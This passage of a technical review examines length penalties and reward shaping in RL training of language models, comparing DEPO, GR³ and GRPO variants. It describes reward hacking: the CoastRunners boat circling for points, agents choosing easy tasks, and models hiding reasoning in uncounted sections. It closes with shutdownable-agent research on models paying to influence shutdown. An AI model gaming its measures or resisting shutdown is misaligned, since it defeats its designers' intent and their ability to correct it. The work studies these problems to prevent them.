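The difficulty is to remove useless checks and keep useful ones. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, try to do this with a method called DEPO. A second language model, which has the answer key, finds the first sentence in a response that reaches the correct answer. DEPO then gives less weight to the reasoning after that sentence. It multiplies the advantage of those tokens by

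1 − β(1 − e^(−βK)),

where K is the number of redundant steps and β is 0.5. One redundant step reduces the weight to 0.80, five reduce it to 0.54, and it never falls below 0.5. A check that turns a wrong answer into the correct one keeps its full weight, because it comes before the first correct answer.

The trained model has no answer key, so it has to learn to recognise unnecessary checks from other signs. It made about half as many redundant checks as a model trained with GRPO, but scored between two and three percentage points lower on AIME 2024 and 2025. Tan and colleagues suggest that it scored lower because its shorter responses leave out some complex reasoning.

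Fewer checks may not be the cause. DEPO also includes a length penalty, and keeping that penalty while removing the lower weight on redundant steps reduced average accuracy from 71.1% to 68.9%, so the part of DEPO that targets checks seems to have helped accuracy. The difference from GRPO may also be partly chance, because there are so few AIME questions.

### Choosing easy tasks

An agent that picks its own tasks can raise its reward rate without getting better at any of them. Suppose a programming agent receives a reward of 1 for every bug report it closes. A spelling mistake takes 2 minutes to fix and a serious crash takes 60. While the queue contains spelling mistakes, the agent earns 0.5 per minute by fixing them, compared with 0.017 per minute for fixing the crash.

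The designer can prevent this by assigning the tasks, or by rewarding them according to their importance. In this example, fixing the crash would have to earn more than 30. Dividing by the length of the shortest successful attempt, as MobileRL does, would limit the reward for either task to at most 1, but the agent could still collect thirty of those rewards in the time it takes to fix one crash.

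In the language-model experiments described so far, the models are given their tasks and choose only how much work to do on each question, so the experiments don't test this prediction.

### Work that L doesn't count

When Wu and colleagues penalised paragraphs, their model wrote longer ones. Similarly, an agent penalised for each tool call can write one script that runs twenty searches, which reduces L, the number of tool calls, from 20 to 1. If each call takes two seconds to start and each search costs one cent, the script saves 38 seconds but still costs 20 cents. It is a real improvement if the designer wanted to save time, but a shortcut if the aim was to save money.

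Many models write their reasoning in one section and their answer in another, so if L counts only the reasoning section, a model can also continue to reason in the answer section. DEPO has a similar loophole because it lowers the weight of redundant checks only up to the marker that ends the reasoning section, so a check in the answer section keeps its full weight.

DEPO also counts redundant steps by looking for set phrases, such as "wait" and "double-check". Without the lower weight on these steps, the model averaged 4.8 of them per response instead of 3.5, but its responses were only 6% longer. The extra steps may be short, or the model trained with the lower weight may have learned to check its work using other phrases, but Tan and colleagues don't test either explanation.

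Models can also game a length measure by making their answers longer. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that with enough training, models exploited a reward for longer answers, and that a penalty for repetition reduced the problem. The penalty worked best with a low discount factor, which applied it mainly to the repeated tokens and those just before them.

A designer can look for these shifts by recording every resource the agent uses, including those L doesn't count. If the use of an uncounted resource rises as L falls, the designer can add that resource to L, weighted by its actual price.

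### Circling for points

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

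Dividing by time would not reliably fix this. If every run lasts equally long, division doesn't change which behaviour scores higher. If finishing the race ends the run, division favours whichever behaviour earns points faster. Suppose the race earns 1,000 points in 100 seconds, or 10 per second. Circling at 5 points per second for 400 seconds earns a higher total, 2,000 points, but at a lower rate, so division would favour the race. If circling instead earned 60 points every five seconds, or 12 per second, division would favour circling, just as the cargo ship does best by repeating its best loop.

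This happens because the points don't measure progress. The designer can give each position on the course a value and reward the boat for changes in that value. Any loop that returns to its starting point then earns zero, however quickly the boat completes it. Dividing by time then favours a fast finish.

### When the length penalty takes over

Even a small length penalty can also make training collapse. Arora and Zanette trace this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

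Suppose every answer to a question is correct, and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α for the longest and 1 for the shortest. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The advantage of the shortest answer is therefore

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73.

The penalty strength α cancels, as the penalty per unit of activity did in the experiments where that penalty was adaptive. For comparison, if half the answers are wrong and there is no length penalty, a correct answer gets an advantage of 1. Training therefore pushes the model harder to be brief on questions it has mastered than to be correct on questions it is still learning. As the model improves, more groups consist entirely of correct answers, so more of the training goes toward making answers shorter.

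When Arora and Zanette trained a model this way, its responses shortened rapidly and its accuracy fell sharply. Their remedy is to leave out the division, so that each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same question. If all eight responses are correct and their rewards average 1 − α/2, the shortest gets an advantage of 0.57α. If half of the eight are wrong, each correct one gets 0.57, ignoring the length penalty. With α set to 0.1, the push towards brevity is therefore a tenth as strong as the push towards correct answers, as the designer intended.

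Arora and Zanette tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At α = 0.1, the larger model's responses to MATH questions fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. At α = 0.2, the larger model used 77% fewer tokens on primary-school problems than a model trained without a length penalty, and 22% fewer on AIME 2024. The strongest penalty, α = 0.4, lowered accuracy more, so a length penalty can still do harm without the division. Arora and Zanette think responses shortened too quickly at this setting for the model to adapt.

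Li, Lou and colleagues (*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, 2026) tried the same penalty in a longer training run and got much worse results. The table compares 1.5-billion-parameter models after 800 steps. It also includes a model that could write at most 4,000 tokens in training, and one trained with their own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³).

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
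|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, strength 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 tokens | 76.0%, 1,349 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, strength 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 tokens | 60.5%, 1,265 tokens |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 tokens | 86.5%, 1,438 tokens |
| GR³ | 44.0%, 8,760 tokens | 88.7%, 2,405 tokens |

The penalty barely affected accuracy on the harder test but lowered it by up to 27 points on the easier one. In one example, the model was asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote a single line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

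Li and colleagues blame the errors on the penalty's formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the lengths. On easy questions the correct responses have similar lengths, so the standard deviation is small and a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. Short responses alone don't explain the errors, because the model with the 4,000-token limit used about as many tokens on MATH500 and got 86.5% right.

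The division that Arora and Zanette warn against may be another cause. Li and colleagues report using GRPO's standard advantage, which includes this division. Making the penalty twenty times as strong shortened MATH500 responses by only 6%, as we would expect if the division mostly cancels the penalty's strength. Repeating the comparison with Arora and Zanette's advantage formula would show which explanation is right.

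GR³ multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length. When Li and colleagues instead subtracted a length penalty from the reward for every response, responses shortened rapidly and performance fell badly at every penalty strength they tried. They argue that subtraction lets a model raise its score by being brief even when its answer is wrong.

Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation makes this much worse. Take four wrong answers of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. If any penalty per token is subtracted, however small, the shortest answer gets an advantage of +1.34. With multiplication, all four score zero and the model learns nothing from them. Their result is therefore good evidence against combining subtraction with GRPO's standard advantage, but not against subtraction in general.

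Dividing by quantities other than length can probably cause the same problem. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), an agent trained with GRPO to use a simulated shopping site scored 60.4%. An additional reward for predictions, given throughout each run, reduced this to 1.0%. A variant labelled "mean-only", which appears to leave out the division by the standard deviation, scored 59.4%. These are single runs, but they fit the idea that dividing by the standard deviation can turn a minor reward into the main one.

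### When correct answers get negative advantages

A length penalty can give a long correct answer a negative advantage, as in the MobileRL example of a 40-step success. DEPO gives a correct answer a reward of 1, minus 0.2(1 − e^(−0.2n)) for each standard deviation its length is above the average for correct answers, where n is the number of correct answers in the group. If seven of eight answers are correct, the deduction is about 0.15 per standard deviation and the group's mean reward is 0.875, so any correct answer more than 0.83 standard deviations above that average length gets a negative advantage.

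Wrong answers can also get positive advantages. DEPO gives a reward of 0 to a wrong answer and −1 to an answer that exceeds the maximum length. If a group has five wrong answers and three that are too long, the mean reward is −0.375 and each of the five wrong answers gets an advantage of +0.77.

Tan and colleagues correct both by clipping the advantages:

- If a correct answer has an advantage below the smallest positive one in its group, DEPO raises it to that value.
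- If a wrong answer has a positive advantage, DEPO sets it to zero.

A long correct answer still gets less encouragement than a short one, but training never discourages it.

These signs are mathematically correct. An answer with a below-average reward is supposed to become less likely, and a wrong answer does score higher than an endless one under DEPO's rewards. Clipping changes the goal so that correctness counts for more than the stated reward implies, which is probably what the designer wants. Tan and colleagues link the signs to lower accuracy in preliminary runs, but their main results don't include a version without clipping, so we can't tell how much clipping contributes.

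Li and colleagues deal with the problem by limiting the penalty. GR³ multiplies the reward R for a response of ℓ tokens by

1 / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄),

where ℓ̄ is the average length in the group. Multiplying the top and bottom by ℓ̄/α shows that this is proportional to R/(s + ℓ), with s = ℓ̄/α. GR³ is therefore reward per token with an artificial setup cost. The researchers use α = 0.33 for mathematics, which makes s about three times the length of an average response.

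This protects against guessing as long as most responses are long. With an average of 2,000 tokens, s is about 6,000, far above the 107 needed in the guessing example. The protection weakens if responses get shorter, because s shrinks with them. In that example, it would fail once the average fell to about 35 tokens, when nearly every response would already be a guess.

To choose α, Li and colleagues first considered requiring every correct answer to have a positive advantage. They prove that this is impossible when nearly all the answers are correct, because the advantages in a group add up to zero and some correct answers have to be below average. They therefore protect only a typical good answer, one with the highest reward in its group, R_max, and average length. Its rescaled reward must be at least the group's mean rescaled reward:

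R_max / (1 + α) ≥ mean rescaled reward.

Suppose a group has three correct answers of 500 tokens and a wrong one of 2,500, so the average length is 1,000 tokens. At α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length would score 0.75, above the group's mean score of 0.64, so the condition holds. At α = 1 both scores are 0.5, and with any larger α the condition fails.

Early in training, the researchers try several values of α and keep the largest one for which the condition holds in at least 99.9% of groups. They leave out groups in which every answer has the highest reward, because the condition fails there unless all the answers are equally long. This also removes the groups in which Arora and Zanette found that α cancels.

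Both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The two studies tested with different length limits, so each method should be compared with the GRPO result to its left.

| Test | GRPO, 16,000-token limit | DEPO | GRPO, 32,000-token limit | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0%, 9,913 | 52.7%, 6,580 | 57.1%, 11,079 | 60.1%, 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.0%, 10,709 | 39.2%, 7,092 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 46.9%, 8,582 |
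| AMC 2023 | 88.1%, 5,613 | 90.5%, 3,215 | 90.3%, 7,256 | 93.0%, 3,090 |
| MATH500 | 93.4%, 3,527 | 94.4%, 2,318 | 92.1%, 5,006 | 94.0%, 1,764 |

GR³ gave shorter and more accurate responses than GRPO on all four tests. On programming tasks, it used about a third to a half fewer tokens, with accuracy within one percentage point of GRPO's. At α = 1, responses were much shorter still, but accuracy improved less from the starting model's. This is the best result so far for an objective close to reward per token, though this version adds a large constant to the length before dividing.

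### No preference about length

Sometimes a designer wants an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. An agent that gets more reward from longer runs has a reason to resist being switched off. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) points out that a preference for short runs could also be harmful, because an agent might misbehave to get itself switched off.

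The goal is an agent that chooses at random between the available run lengths, then does as well as it can in the length it has chosen. In the main example, an agent moves around a small grid and collects coins. The run ends after 4 steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to 8. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent that maximises total reward therefore always presses the button, while one that maximises reward per step never presses it, because 2/4 is greater than 3/8.

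Their reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays a series of runs on the same grid, and the reward falls for lengths it has already chosen often. In run i, a coin of value c earns

d^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The value of d is between 0 and 1, and the experiments use 0.9. Dividing by m instead of by the number of steps makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable.

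After two long runs, the best coin earns 0.9 in a third long run and 1.11 in a short run. In the last of 64 consecutive long runs, it earns only 0.036. Alternating between lengths would avoid this drop, but the agent can't remember its earlier runs or tell which run it is in. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects the most it can in each.

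Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when it picks two lengths equally often and 0 when it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Ten agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while ten trained on the plain value of the coins averaged 0.20 and 0.94. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others.

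The method doesn't require the designer to know m exactly. With one coin worth 1 and the other worth anything from 0.1 to 10, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when the researchers left out the division by m. A designer can still use discounting to make the agent finish its task sooner, because the agent only has to be neutral about when the run ends.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice in RL Agents and LLMs*, tested whether this carries over to situations outside the training data. They trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. With two training methods, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. Their usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than that of agents trained on plain coin values, perhaps because choosing at random reduces overfitting. A language model that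 answered multiple-choice questions about such grids scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness.

The hope behind this work, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, is that an agent with no preference for longer runs has less reason to try to avoid shutdown, since such attempts often aim at future gains. But an agent that chooses at random between two fixed lengths might still interfere with the off switch. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent willing to leave its run length to chance wouldn't give anything up to change the odds. They call the argument somewhat speculative because it depends on further assumptions about how advanced agents choose.

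The researchers' post *Towards shutdownable agents* reports a more direct test, in which language models could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happens. DReST training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. However, a model that pays with probability 0.30 is still far from indifferent to shutdown in the sense the argument requires.
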